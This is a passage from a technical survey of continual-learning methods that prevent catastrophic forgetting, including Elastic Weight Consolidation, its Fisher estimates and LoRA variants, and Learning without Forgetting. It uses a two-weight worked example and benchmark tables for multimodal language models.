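Each term acts like a spring with stiffness Fᵢ that pulls a weight back towards its old value. The setting λ controls how much the old task counts relative to the new one. If F is an average over A's N_A examples and L_B is an average over B's N_B examples, Bayes' rule suggests λ = N_A / N_B, which is 1 for tasks of equal size.

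Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on handwritten digits, with a different fixed shuffling of the pixels for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier shufflings. An equal penalty on every weight preserved the first task but left too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, the network retained the first task and learned the second. They then trained a single network on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game from 0 (random play) to 1 (human level or better). Without EWC, the total stayed below 1 out of 10. With EWC, the network learned several games, although it did not match ten separate networks.

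### The two-weight example with a diagonal and a full penalty

In the running example, the starting weights (1, 1) solve task A (input (1, 1), target 2) but not task B (input (1, 0), target 0). To apply EWC, we treat the model's output as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. The loss is then half the squared error, which for B is ½w1². The gradient on A is the output error times A's input x. Averaging the outer product of this gradient with itself over answers sampled from the model's output distribution gives the Fisher matrix x xᵀ, which for x = (1, 1) is a 2 by 2 matrix of ones.

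The diagonal version keeps F₁ = F₂ = 1 and drops the two ones off the diagonal. With λ = 1 the loss is

½w1² + ½(w1 − 1)² + ½(w2 − 1)²

The minimum is at (0.5, 1). A's output is then 1.5 and B's is 0.5, so the model misses both targets by half a unit. Changing λ only moves the error from one task to the other:

| Penalty | Final weights | Output on A (target 2) | Output on B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
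| None | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Diagonal, λ = 0.1 | (0.09, 1) | 1.09 | 0.09 |
| Diagonal, λ = 1 | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Diagonal, λ = 10 | (0.91, 1) | 1.91 | 0.91 |
| Full matrix, any λ above 0 | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |

With the full matrix, the penalty at λ = 1 becomes ½(w1 + w2 − 2)². This equals A's loss because the quadratic approximation is exact for this linear model. Both parts of the total loss reach zero at (0, 2), the solution that joint training finds.

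The off-diagonal entries capture the fact that A's loss depends only on the sum of the two weights, so a fall in w1 does no harm if w2 rises by the same amount. The diagonal penalty treats each weight separately, so it penalises this harmless change and does not push w2 up when w1 falls. It can also be too small. If both weights rise by 0.1, A's true loss rises by 0.02, but the diagonal penalty is only 0.01.

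Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a similar weakness in a real network that could play Breakout by adding noise to its weights. Noise that was smaller on weights with high Fisher values did less damage than uniform noise, so the diagonal does carry useful information. But noise added only to weights that were irrelevant according to the Fisher estimate, which should have done no damage, hurt the score just as much as the scaled noise. They concluded that the method is overconfident about which weights are unimportant.

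A compromise is to store a few directions instead of the whole matrix. In the example, one direction is enough because F is the outer product of a single vector with itself. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) applies this idea to image generators, where a single direction approximates the Fisher matrix well. This is a property of diffusion models, so the result may not carry over to a model like LLaVA.

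### Running the penalty over a sequence

For a sequence of tasks, the procedure is:

1. Train on the current task until its stage ends.
2. Before deleting the task's data, compute its Fisher values F_t at the final weights.
3. Update the running total, F ← γF + F_t, where γ is 1 or slightly less.
4. Save a copy of the current weights as the new θ*, then delete the data and F_t.
5. Train on the next task with the penalty, then return to step 2.

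To protect abilities the base model already had, a team should also run steps 2 to 4 once before the first stage, on examples of what the base model does well.

Step 2 does not need the whole dataset. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used 100 mini-batches for each Atari game. In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) estimate that the step usually takes about as much computation as training on a few hundred or a few thousand examples.

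EWC stores each weight's current value, old value and Fisher value. At two bytes per number, these take up 42 gigabytes for a 7-billion-weight model, not counting the optimiser's memory.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggested either a separate penalty for each old task or a single combined one. Huszár pointed out in a 2018 note that separate penalties count the early tasks more than once. In the two-weight example, with the diagonal penalty and λ = 1, the model is at w1 = 0.5 after A and B, a compromise between A, which pulls w1 towards 1, and B, which pulls it towards 0. If the third stage uses one spring for A anchored at 1 and another for B anchored at 0.5, their combined pull is towards 0.75. This counts A twice, because the anchor at 0.5 already includes A's pull. A single spring with the summed stiffness of 2, anchored at 0.5, gives the correct pull. The running total in step 3 does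 this and keeps the storage constant however many tasks there are.

The factor γ, when below 1, reduces the weight of old tasks at each new stage. With γ = 0.9, the first of eight tasks has 53% of its original weight during the last stage. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, varied γ while teaching an image classifier the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 in ten stages. The final average accuracy stayed between 87.5 and 88.2 for every value from 0.3 to 1, and fell to 86.6 at γ = 0, where the penalty protects only the task before the current one.

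Fisher values also go out of date, because each task's values describe the model at the end of that task's training stage. Zheng and colleagues checked this by recomputing the values for old tasks after later stages. The ranking of the weights by importance changed little, but the relative sizes of the Fisher values drifted further with every stage. A long sequence therefore weakens the penalty even if γ is 1.

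### Computing the Fisher information

Papers that use EWC rarely explain how they computed F, and the available code differs. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared the common versions on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each. Each score below is the mean of 30 runs at the best λ for that version:

| Version | How it computes F | Final accuracy | Training time |
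|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Squared gradient for every possible label, weighted by the model's probability for it | 84.91 | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 images | The same, on a random subset | 84.57 | 668 s |
| Sampled | Squared gradient for one label drawn from the model's own distribution | 83.77 | 817 s |
| Empirical | Squared gradient for the correct label | 83.28 | 817 s |
| Batched | Correct labels, with gradients added up over 128 images before squaring | 83.38 | 667 s |
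| No penalty | | 69.53 | 627 s |

van de Ven recommends the exact version on a subset of the data. The evidence for it is moderate, since the standard error of each score is about 0.7 points and the largest gap between versions is 1.6. Any of the versions is far better than no penalty.

The versions differ more in the λ they need. On an easier sequence of digit tasks, all of them reached about 99% accuracy, but the best λ for the batched version was orders of magnitude larger than for the exact one. A classifier with two labels shows how such gaps arise. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the squared gradient with respect to the difference between its two output scores is 0.0001 for the correct label and 0.98 for the wrong one. The exact version weights these by the labels' probabilities, 0.99 and 0.01, which gives 0.0099. The empirical version uses only the correct label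 and gets 0.0001, so it needs a λ about 100 times as large for the same penalty.

Batching also changes the scale. At a minimum of the loss, the gradients of different examples largely cancel, so code that averages the gradients of 128 examples before squaring gets roughly 1/128 of the per-example value. Li, Dangel and colleagues show that both values estimate the same matrix on different scales, so multiplying the batched value by the batch size corrects for this.

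With this correction, Fisher values need no extra computation, because the Adam optimiser already keeps a running average of squared batch gradients for every weight it trains. Li, Dangel and colleagues used that average in place of the Fisher diagonal in six settings, and it performed about as well. However, the average reflects older weights as well as the final ones, because at Adam's default setting it covers roughly the last thousand steps.

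The exact version is impractical for a multimodal language model because each answer token has as many possible labels as there are vocabulary entries (32,000 for Vicuna), and each label needs its own gradient. In the sampled version, which is practical, the model generates an answer to an old image and question, and the team squares the gradient of that answer's log-probability. This needs no reference answers, but the estimate can be noisy when the model is confident. In the two-label classifier, 99 draws out of 100 give 0.0001, so the estimate depends on whether the rare wrong label comes up.

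### When the model is confident

A well-trained model usually assigns high probability to the correct answers in its training data, so the empirical Fisher underestimates the importance of nearly every weight. The two-weight model is an extreme case because it fits A perfectly, which makes the gradient on A's correct answer zero. The empirical Fisher values are therefore also zero, and EWC ends at (0, 1), as it would without a penalty.

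Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, identify this as the main reason EWC has performed poorly. They flip the sign of all the output scores, but only while computing the importance values. A confident correct prediction then produces scores like those of a confident mistake, so the gradient is large and concentrated on the weights that support the correct class.

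They tested this on ViLT, a small vision-language model, with four tasks in sequence: general questions about images (VQAv2), judging statements about pairs of photographs (NLVR2), deciding whether an image supports a statement (SNLI-VE) and commonsense reasoning (VCR).

| Task | EWC, just learned | EWC, end | Flipped scores, just learned | Flipped scores, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 67.89 | 18.70 | 67.72 | 33.61 |
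| NLVR2 | 72.85 | 52.13 | 72.77 | 66.51 |
| SNLI-VE | 74.60 | 41.84 | 74.58 | 50.86 |
| VCR | 59.30 | 59.30 | 59.38 | 59.38 |

The final average rose from 42.99 to 52.59 without any loss on new tasks. With standard EWC, accuracy on NLVR2 had been close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Flipping the scores also makes the penalty much stronger, so the comparison does not show that it ranks the weights better. In the two-label classifier at 0.99, it raises the importance almost 10,000-fold, from 0.0001 to 0.98. Liu and Chang kept the hyperparameters of an earlier benchmark and report no search for a larger λ for standard EWC on these tasks. The stronger penalty did not reduce performance on the new tasks, so standard EWC could probably have used a larger λ too. Even with the flipped scores, accuracy on VQAv2 halved.

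### Choosing λ

Published values of λ span several orders of magnitude:

| Work | Model | Importance estimate | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirkpatrick and colleagues | Atari network | Fisher, 100 mini-batches | 400 |
| He and colleagues (2023) | BLIP2, InstructBLIP | Fisher and others | 100,000,000 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Image classifier with LoRA | Exact Fisher | 100,000 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Image classifier with LoRA | Empirical Fisher | 10,000,000 |
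| *SEFE* | LLaVA-1.5 with LoRA | Size of earlier updates | 2,500 |

All of these values are far from the value of about 1 that Bayes' rule suggests for tasks of similar size. The two rows for Zheng and colleagues come from the same model and data, and the hundredfold gap between them matches the gap expected for the two-label classifier at 99% confidence. The sampled version should behave like the exact one, yet it also did best at 10,000,000, perhaps because the model was so confident that the rare labels were seldom sampled.

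Copying λ from another paper is therefore unsafe unless the Fisher code, the loss and the model are the same. In *Continual Instruction Tuning for Large Multimodal Models*, He, Guo and colleagues (2023) chose λ so that the penalty was roughly as large as the task loss. That is a reasonable starting point, but the two have to be compared some way into the stage, because the penalty is zero until the weights move.

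Dividing F by its mean makes λ easier to transfer between Fisher versions. The team can then try powers of ten on the first two or three tasks, checking both the final average and the just-learned average. Scores on old tasks fall if λ is too small, while too large a λ leaves the model scoring well below a separate copy tuned on each new task alone. A very large λ can also make training unstable. In the two-weight example, with plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.1, w1 swings ever more widely around its target for any λ above 19.

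Zheng and colleagues tried penalty strengths from 10 to 10 billion and found that 10 million worked across four image datasets, so the search may not need repeating for every dataset. At the low end, a slightly stronger penalty sometimes gave worse results, so someone who searches only a few low values could wrongly conclude that the penalty does harm.

### Where the penalty goes with LoRA

LoRA trains two thin matrices, A and B, and only their product AB affects the model's output. Different pairs can give the same product, so applying EWC to A and B separately, with Fisher values for the entries of each, can penalise changes that leave the model the same. If A and B were single numbers, for example, moving from 2 × 3 to 1 × 6 would be penalised even though the product is unchanged. Zheng and colleagues prove that separate penalties generally differ from a penalty on the full weights, because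 they leave out the interaction between A and B.

Their method, EWC-LoRA, penalises the product. Each stage starts with a new pair, with A at zero, on top of the frozen weights from the previous stage. Since those frozen weights are the old values θ*, the product AB is exactly the change that EWC should penalise:

L(A, B) = L_t(A, B) + (λ/2) Σᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ (AB)ᵢⱼ²

At the end of the stage, the method computes gradients with respect to the full weight matrix, squares them to update F, and merges AB into the weights. The merged LoRA baseline that did well on the five domains merges AB in the same way, so setting λ to zero gives the right baseline for EWC-LoRA.

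Zheng and colleagues compared the options on an image classifier tuned on CIFAR-100 in ten stages. Stability here is the share of each task's best accuracy that remains at the end, and plasticity is the accuracy on a task just after learning it, as a share of what a model tuned on that task alone achieves.

| Penalty | Final average | Stability | Plasticity | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.99 | 87.56 | 98.86 | 0 GB |
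| On AB, Fisher computed once in advance | 83.87 | 93.15 | 94.74 | 1 GB |
| On A and B separately | 86.41 | 94.23 | 96.47 | 4 GB |
| On AB, Fisher updated after each stage | 87.91 | 94.45 | 97.99 | 6 GB |

The separate penalties retained almost as much as EWC-LoRA but interfered more with new learning. Across four image datasets, EWC-LoRA raised the final average by 8.92 points over plain LoRA and had the highest score on three. On the fourth, ImageNet-R, whose drawings and renderings are more varied, EWC-LoRA scored 72.86 and CL-LoRA, which uses separate adapters for different tasks, scored 78.72. On four text-classification tasks with a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, EWC-LoRA averaged 63.08 and O-LoRA 60.01. None of these experiments used a multimodal language model.

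Penalising changes to the product of A and B uses up part of the memory LoRA saves, because F has a value for every entry of the full weight matrix, many times more numbers than LoRA trains. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, memory use during training rose from about 18 to 24 gigabytes, while training time barely increased. Reusing Adam's squared gradients does not avoid the need for F, because with LoRA the optimiser keeps them only for A and B.

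EWC-LoRA also uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. In the two-weight example, a rank-one update can change the weights in any way, so the result is again (0.5, 1).

### Other ways to estimate importance

Several relatives of EWC keep the quadratic penalty and replace the Fisher values with another measure.

**Synaptic Intelligence (SI)** measures importance during training by adding up how much each weight's movement contributed to the fall in the loss, so it needs no extra pass over the data afterwards. But it does not protect abilities that the base model already had, because there is no training run in which to measure which weights matter for them. In the two-weight example, the model solves A before any training, so SI assigns zero importance to both weights and they end at (0, 1).

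**Memory Aware Synapses (MAS)** measures how much the size of the model's output changes when a weight changes. It needs old inputs but not their answers. In the two-weight example, both importance values are 1 and the result is (0.5, 1), as with the Fisher diagonal. Liu and Chang found that MAS can protect too much in a classifier. A class with a very large negative score has a probability near zero and hardly affects the prediction, but its weights still get a high importance value.

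In Liu and Chang's tests on image classifiers, the methods ranked in a fairly consistent order. On Tiny-ImageNet, where the networks learned 100 classes first and 100 more in five batches, final accuracy was 7.46% for SI, 9.74% for EWC, 25.53% for MAS and 38.24% for EWC with flipped scores. These networks were small and had no pretraining, so the results are weak evidence of how the methods would perform on LLaVA.

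**RegLoRA**, the weight penalty in *SEFE*, uses neither gradients nor old data. After each stage, it marks the 2% of entries in the product AB with the largest absolute values, then merges the product into the model. In later stages, the loss includes λ times the absolute value of any new change at a marked position. The reasoning is that a few entries hold most of what a stage learned, since the largest 1% are on average 580 times the size of the smallest 1%. Like SI, RegLoRA protects only what the model learned during the sequence.

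The ablations on CoIN, all with varied answer styles, support placing the penalty on the product:

| Penalty in *SEFE* | Final average | BWT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.88 | −20.26 |
| Largest 2% of entries in A and in B | 48.47 | −20.35 |
| Largest 2% of entries in AB | 58.57 | −10.45 |
| Largest 1% of entries in AB | 58.71 | −9.91 |
| All entries in AB | 54.66 | −13.07 |

Penalising A and B gained almost nothing, but penalising their product gained more than 10 points. Restraining every entry equally, with no estimate of importance, still gained 6.78 points (last row), nearly two-thirds of the full effect. Much of RegLoRA's benefit on CoIN therefore comes from making later updates smaller, and a lower learning rate or a smaller rank might provide some of that. On CIFAR-100, Zheng and colleagues found that a uniform penalty on AB scored 83.02, about the same as no penalty.

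**Weighting by task similarity** addresses two problems with accumulating importance over many tasks. A sum makes the model harder to change with each task, and a decaying average gradually stops protecting the early tasks. For each weight, He et al. store only its highest importance so far and the task that produced it. They multiply the penalty by 1 − s, where s is the similarity between that task and the new one, so weights that were important to a similar task can change more. They compute the similarity from the average embeddings of the images, instructions and answers. The gain was small when they started from BLIP2, which is not instruction-tuned (58.96 against 58.75 for EWC alone), and 1.5 points when they started from the instruction-tuned InstructBLIP.

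Two other proposals adjust the Fisher values by part of the model or by the behaviour of the gradients. *Continual Learning with Elastic Regularization and Synthetic Replay for Federated MLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) computes separate Fisher values for the image encoder, the language model and the connector, because forgetting may affect one and not the others. The Fisher diagonal already has one value per weight, so splitting it into three groups changes nothing unless each group has its own λ or scaling. Separate scaling could be useful, since restoring LLaVA's adapters recovered a very different amount of lost accuracy from restoring its connector.

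*Prompt-Aware Adaptive Elastic Weight Consolidation for Continual Learning in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) reduces the protection of weights whose gradients vary a lot between examples, treating them as unstable. This is hard to reconcile with the derivation of EWC. At a minimum of the loss, the average gradient is zero, so the variance of a weight's gradient is its Fisher value, and the adjustment weakens the penalty on the weights that EWC protects most.

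All these estimates describe tasks that the team has trained on or has examples of. The base model's original training data is often unavailable, so Hwang and colleagues propose Model-Dowser, which scores the importance of the base model's weights without old data. *AWARe* takes the same idea to its extreme by freezing the parts of the model that respond most strongly to sample inputs, which is equivalent to an infinite penalty on changing those weights.

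### What the penalty achieved on the first multimodal benchmarks

He and colleagues ran the first broad test of weight penalties on multimodal language models. Their results still contain the clearest evidence on when a weight penalty works. Otherwise they are mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2023 and the researchers trained only the connector, keeping the image encoder and the language model frozen.

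One sequence started from BLIP2, which had learned to match images with text but had no instruction tuning. Its tasks were Flickr30k captions, TextCaps (captions that mention text in the image), VQAv2, OCR-VQA and GQA. The other started from InstructBLIP, which has the same design but had already trained jointly on many instruction datasets. Its tasks were Flickr30k, VizWiz, TextVQA and GQA, and its scores also cover the datasets from the joint training. Forgetting is the average drop from each task's best earlier score.

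| Method | BLIP2, final average | BLIP2, forgetting | InstructBLIP, final average | InstructBLIP, forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 45.56 | 49.22 | 59.25 | 21.09 |
| MAS | 55.89 | 32.17 | | |
| EWC | 58.75 | 25.76 | 69.99 | 8.24 |
| SI | 60.03 | 20.38 | | |
| Replay of 1% of old data | 80.94 | 4.79 | 71.99 | 6.97 |

EWC closed 37% of the gap between sequential fine-tuning and replay when training started from BLIP2, and 84% when it started from InstructBLIP. He and colleagues did not run SI or MAS from InstructBLIP because they could not compute the importance values separately for each dataset in the joint training.

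He and colleagues think that joint tuning teaches the model to follow instructions, whereas a model without it only fits one dataset at a time. In their example, the model captioned a Flickr30k photograph after later stages of tuning. After tuning on TextCaps, it described writing on objects that had none. After tuning on VQAv2, its captions became very short. The descriptions were otherwise roughly right, so much of the loss was in the form of the answer.

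To support this, they ran sequential fine-tuning on the second sequence from both starting points. Average forgetting on the new tasks was 41.94 from BLIP2 and 23.94 from InstructBLIP. Most of the difference came from Flickr30k captions, where the final score was 33.43 from BLIP2 and 79.91 from InstructBLIP. The final VizWiz scores were almost identical. This shows that joint tuning reduces forgetting, but not that it makes EWC more effective, because they did not repeat the comparison with EWC. The two EWC results come from different tasks, and a λ of 100,000,000 may have suited one sequence better than the other.

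Later results offer only indirect evidence that a weight penalty works best once the model can already follow different instructions. CoIN's experiments, and later *SEFE*'s, start from a version of LLaVA without instruction tuning, the condition in which He and colleagues found weight penalties weak. RegLoRA still raised the final average in that setting by more than 10 points, after varied answer styles had taught the model several forms of reply, which fits this explanation. ViLT also had no instruction tuning, and it lost most of its VQAv2 accuracy under standard EWC. A proper test would run the same penalty over the same task sequence from base models with and without instruction tuning, with a separate search for λ in each case.

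## Penalising changes in the outputs: Learning without Forgetting

EWC holds the weights near their old values, but users see only the outputs, and many different weights can produce the same outputs. *Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) penalises changes in the outputs instead. Its method, LwF, compares the model's outputs on the new task's inputs with those of its earlier version, so it doesn't need the old data, even to compute importance values.

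### The previous model as a reference

Li and Hoiem worked with image classifiers in which all tasks shared most layers and each task had its own output layer. They added a task in three steps:

1. Run the old network on every image of the new task and record the probabilities it gives to the old task's labels.
2. Add an output layer for the new task and train it alone until it converges, as a warm-up.
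3. Train the whole network so that the new output layer gives the correct new labels and the old output layer still gives the recorded probabilities.

Learning without Forgetting, for example, taught a network already trained on ImageNet to name bird species. For each bird photograph, the new output layer was trained to name the species, while the ImageNet layer was trained to give the same probabilities as before. Training a model to match another model's output probabilities is called distillation, and here the other model is the same network before it was trained on birds.

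A multimodal language model has no separate output layer for each task, because all tasks share one vocabulary. The new task's answers and the old model's probabilities are therefore training targets for the same outputs and can conflict directly.

### The loss for a model that generates text

At the start of a stage, the team freezes a copy of the current model. For an input x (image and instruction) with answer tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, the loss is

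L = Σᵢ [ −log p(aᵢ | x, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁) + λ τ² KL(p_oldᵗ ‖ pᵗ) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the new answer. The second compares the frozen model's probabilities for the next token, p_old, with the new model's, p, over the whole vocabulary. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p_old · log(p_old / p), which is zero when the two are equal. The superscript t means that both sets of probabilities are softened with the temperature τ.

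Suppose only three answers are possible. The old model gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the new model gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. At τ = 1, the divergence is

0.7 · log(0.7/0.1) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.8) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.1) ≈ 1.36 − 0.28 + 0 ≈ 1.08 nats

The temperature raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives unlikely answers more influence. At τ = 2, the old probabilities become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, the new ones become 0.21, 0.59 and 0.21, and the divergence falls to 0.27. Multiplying by τ² brings it back to 1.07. Li and Hoiem chose τ = 2 on held-out data and set λ to 1 in most experiments, but their formula leaves out τ², so the same λ gives a weaker penalty in their version. They also tried other measures of the difference between outputs, which did only slightly worse.

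Without softening, the two terms together train the model on a blend of the correct answer and the old probabilities. If the second answer is correct and λ = 1, the loss is lowest when the three answers have probabilities of 0.35, 0.6 and 0.05, so the model answers correctly but can't become confident. If λ is above 2, the old top answer still has the highest probability, and the model keeps giving it.

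In a sequence like CoIN, such conflicts should be sharpest at the first token, where the frozen old model might begin a sentence but the new task requires an option letter. At later tokens, the old model predicts each token from the preceding tokens of the new answer. The penalty therefore keeps the model being tuned close to how the old model would continue that answer, even though the old model may never have started it that way.

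The extra computation is modest, since the frozen model needs only one forward pass per batch and no gradients. Using a new LoRA adapter for each stage also removes the need for a second copy of the model, because switching off the new adapter restores the previous version.

### The two-weight example

In the running example, the old weights (1, 1) give 1 on task B's input (1, 0), and the correct answer is 0. As with EWC, we treat the output as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, so the divergence between two outputs is half their squared difference. The loss on B with the penalty is

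½w1² + (λ/2)(w1 − 1)²

The minimum is at w1 = λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, LwF ends at (0.5, 1), where A's output is 1.5 instead of 2 and B's is 0.5 instead of 0. In this example, EWC with a diagonal penalty reaches the same weights as LwF for every λ.

LwF cannot reach (0, 2), the solution to both tasks, for any λ. B's input multiplies w2 by zero, so neither term of the loss changes w2. EWC with the full Fisher matrix does reach (0, 2), because that matrix contains the direction of A's input. LwF's only information about A comes from the old model's response to B's input, which depends only on w1.

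Longer sequences add another problem because the reference model changes at every stage. Suppose a third task has the same input and target as B. The frozen model now outputs 0.5, so with λ = 1 the third stage ends at w1 = 0.25, and each further stage of this kind halves w1 again. EWC with a running total of Fisher values would move w1 only to 0.33, since its penalty now includes the values from two tasks. Li and Hoiem likewise recomputed the recorded probabilities before each new task. In their longer sequences, LwF fell behind joint training on the original task as tasks accumulated.

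### How well new inputs stand in for old ones

Li and Hoiem started from AlexNet, an early image classifier that scored about 57% on ImageNet, and added one new task. Its ImageNet accuracy afterwards depended on how much the new images had in common with the old ones:

| New task | Plain fine-tuning | LwF | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (VOC) | 55.3 | 56.2 | 56.9 |
| Indoor scenes | 53.9 | 55.9 | 56.4 |
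| Bird species | 50.9 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 47.0 | 49.8 | 57.0 |

LwF prevented between half and two-thirds of the loss on the first three tasks, but under 30% on digits. Joint training learned both digits and ImageNet with no loss, so the two don't compete for capacity. LwF did worse on digits because the old network's outputs on handwritten digits contain very little information about how it tells dogs from cats.

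LwF matched or slightly beat plain fine-tuning on the new tasks in all four cases. Li and Hoiem think that keeping the old outputs also guards against overfitting. A language model may benefit less, because its old and new answers compete for the same vocabulary.

The warm-up made a large difference to the baseline. Without it, ImageNet accuracy after the bird task was 42.5% for plain fine-tuning and 53.5% for LwF, a lead of 11 points. With it, LwF's lead was under 4 points. Cutting the learning rate of the shared layers to a tenth kept ImageNet accuracy at 52.2%, but bird accuracy fell to 54.9%, against 57.7% for LwF. A lower learning rate was therefore not a substitute for the penalty in AlexNet, although it was in Li and colleagues' later experiments with Qwen2.5-VL.

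They also tried an equal penalty on changes to all the shared weights, which did worse than LwF. Their explanation is that many small weight changes can add up to a large change in the output. They did not test a penalty weighted by importance, such as EWC.

Better inputs can partly make up for the weakness. Mixing the general example with input (1, 2) into task B's data moved the two-weight model's weights to (0, 1.5). An LwF penalty on that input has the same effect without a label, because the old model supplies the target of 3. Li and Hoiem suggested a similar approach for future work, using unlabelled images to represent the old tasks.

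In LLaVA-c, Liu and colleagues use a small, varied set of unlabelled text-only questions. At each stage, the model also processes these questions, and the loss includes the distance between its final hidden layer's output and that of the previous stage's model. The penalty does not apply to the new task's own examples, so it doesn't pull the new answers back towards the old ones, and in their tests the loss on the new task fell almost as fast as in plain tuning. The method suits their aim of preventing the model from answering every question with a word or phrase. But text-only questions never pass through the connector, so the penalty can't directly preserve how the model processes images.

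### LwF, EWC and MoELoRA on CoIN

Chen and colleagues compared three defences, EWC, LwF and MoELoRA, on LLaVA, using 40% of CoIN's training data. For EWC, they computed Fisher values from 1,000 random examples per task. For LwF, they saved "100 logits for each task" (logits are the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities). They set λ to 0.1 for both. MoELoRA, which they adapted for the benchmark, splits the LoRA matrices into several smaller "experts" and trains a gate that sets how much each one contributes to an answer.

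The averages below come from the paper's scores for each task. The last row is a separate run from the same paper, also without a defence against forgetting, with the LoRA rank doubled from 128 to 256.

| Run | Just-learned average | Final average | Running average | BWT | ImageNet at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 55.4 | 30.6 | 33.2 | −24.85 | 7.2 |
| LwF | 52.6 | 33.3 | 35.9 | −19.27 | 8.9 |
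| EWC | 54.7 | 36.7 | 40.4 | −17.94 | 8.2 |
| MoELoRA | 58.4 | 35.9 | 41.1 | −22.50 | 8.9 |
| No defence, rank 256 | 56.1 | 36.2 | 38.3 | −19.8 | 7.6 |

About half of LwF's improvement in backward transfer comes from learning less. Its just-learned average is almost 3 points below the undefended run's, mainly because it scored 38.58 on VQAv2 right after that stage, compared with 56.73 for the undefended run. The final VizWiz score was 14.53 with LwF and 33.05 without a defence. MoELoRA forgot more than the runs with either penalty but learned more, especially at locating objects, where it scored 25.57 right after that stage and the other runs scored about 10 or less.

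None of the defences helped on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from around 95% to under 9% in every run. A weight penalty can do better, since RegLoRA kept ImageNet accuracy at 83.10 in *SEFE*.

Doubling the rank worked about as well as either penalty. It gave nearly the same backward transfer as LwF and a higher final average, so these single runs don't show that LwF or EWC did much. The EWC penalty may also have been much too weak, since λ was 0.1 and published values mostly run from hundreds to millions.

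The LwF run also departs from the original method, which stores nothing from old tasks and computes the old model's outputs on the new inputs. If the saved logits belong to examples from the old tasks, as the description suggests, the run also needed their images and questions, which would make it a small form of replay. The result is therefore weak evidence about LwF as Li and Hoiem designed it. Chen and colleagues add that both EWC and LwF are awkward to combine with distributed training of a large model.

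A later comparison, in which the tasks resemble one another more closely, puts LwF slightly ahead. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Spectrum Regularization for Replay-Free Continual Multimodal LLMs*, split VQAv2 into ten tasks by type of question and trained LLaVA-1.5 on them in turn:

| Method | Final average | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Plain tuning | 44.1 | 18.3 |
| EWC | 45.0 | 15.7 |
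| LwF | 45.8 | 14.2 |
| Replay of old examples | 47.9 | 11.1 |
| Joint training | 55.0 | 0 |

LwF closed only 16% of the gap between plain tuning and joint training, even though all ten tasks ask ordinary questions about similar photographs.

### Preserving the use of evidence as well as the answer

Distillation can keep a model's answer the same while the model shifts from relying on the picture to relying on the wording of the question, as the tests for hidden forgetting showed. Chen, Xiao and Tang turned their test into a training method, reliance-constrained continual learning (RCL), which adds a second penalty to LwF's.

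For each new training example, RCL suppresses the sources of evidence one at a time, as in the test, and uses a softmax to turn the effects into shares. It does this for both the frozen model and the current one, and penalises the difference between their shares, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If a chart and a question swap shares of 75% and 25%, the divergence is 0.13 nats.

The penalty has less weight when the old model was unsure of its answer or when suppressing the evidence hardly affected that answer. The full loss also includes the LwF term and a uniform penalty on changes to the adapter weights. The frozen model is needed only during training, so answering questions takes no more computation than before.

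Chen, Xiao and Tang removed one part at a time on LLaVA-1.5:

| Version | Final average on CoIN | Hidden forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full RCL | 65.01 | 12.9% |
| Without the evidence penalty | 62.44 | 30.4% |
| Without the LwF term | 62.98 | 17.2% |
| Without the penalty on adapter changes | 64.31 | 15.1% |
| Suppressing random parts of the input instead | 62.90 | 24.8% |

The hidden forgetting rates come from a separate sequence of tasks on documents, charts and photographs. The evidence penalty clearly lowers these rates, though RCL trains directly on the kind of measure that the test uses.

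The accuracy results are harder to trust. Without the evidence penalty, RCL is essentially LwF with a uniform weight penalty, and it scores 62.44, but the paper reports only 30.41 for LwF and 32.90 for EWC. A gap of about 30 points between such similar methods suggests that the baselines had different or poorly tuned settings. The figures for plain LoRA and joint training match those in the original CoIN paper, so they probably come from there and not from new runs. Part of the appendix also describes experiments from an unrelated study. The ablation is more reliable, and in it the evidence penalty adds 2.57 points on CoIN.

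Chen, Xiao and Tang report that training with one suppression per source of evidence took 1.56 times as much computation as plain tuning. This reduced the hidden forgetting rate by 79%, while output distillation alone reduced it by 13.9% and added little computation. Using more suppressions per source took much more computation and brought little further benefit.

A team should measure the computation required on its own system before relying on the published figure of 1.56. With two sources of evidence, a literal implementation trains on three versions of each input instead of one and also runs the frozen model on all three. This takes roughly four times the computation of plain tuning, so reaching 1.56 must involve savings that a literal implementation lacks.

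### Preserving patterns of attention

Attention-spectrum regularisation (ASR), which Zhao, Xiao and colleagues published in June 2026, penalises changes inside the model instead of in its output. As a language model processes a question, each word draws on the image features with different weights, called attention. These weights can be laid out on the image's grid to map which parts of the image the model is using. In two kinds of multimodal model, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues found that forgetting was usually worst on skills whose maps had changed most and had lost fine detail, though some skills were forgotten without such a change.

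ASR works as follows:

1. Average the maps for the words that define the question, such as question words, verbs and words for relations.
2. Apply a Fourier transform, which breaks the map into waves of different widths and directions, and keep only the strength of each wave. Moving the pattern across the image leaves these strengths unchanged, apart from effects at the edges, so the model can look in a new place without penalty.
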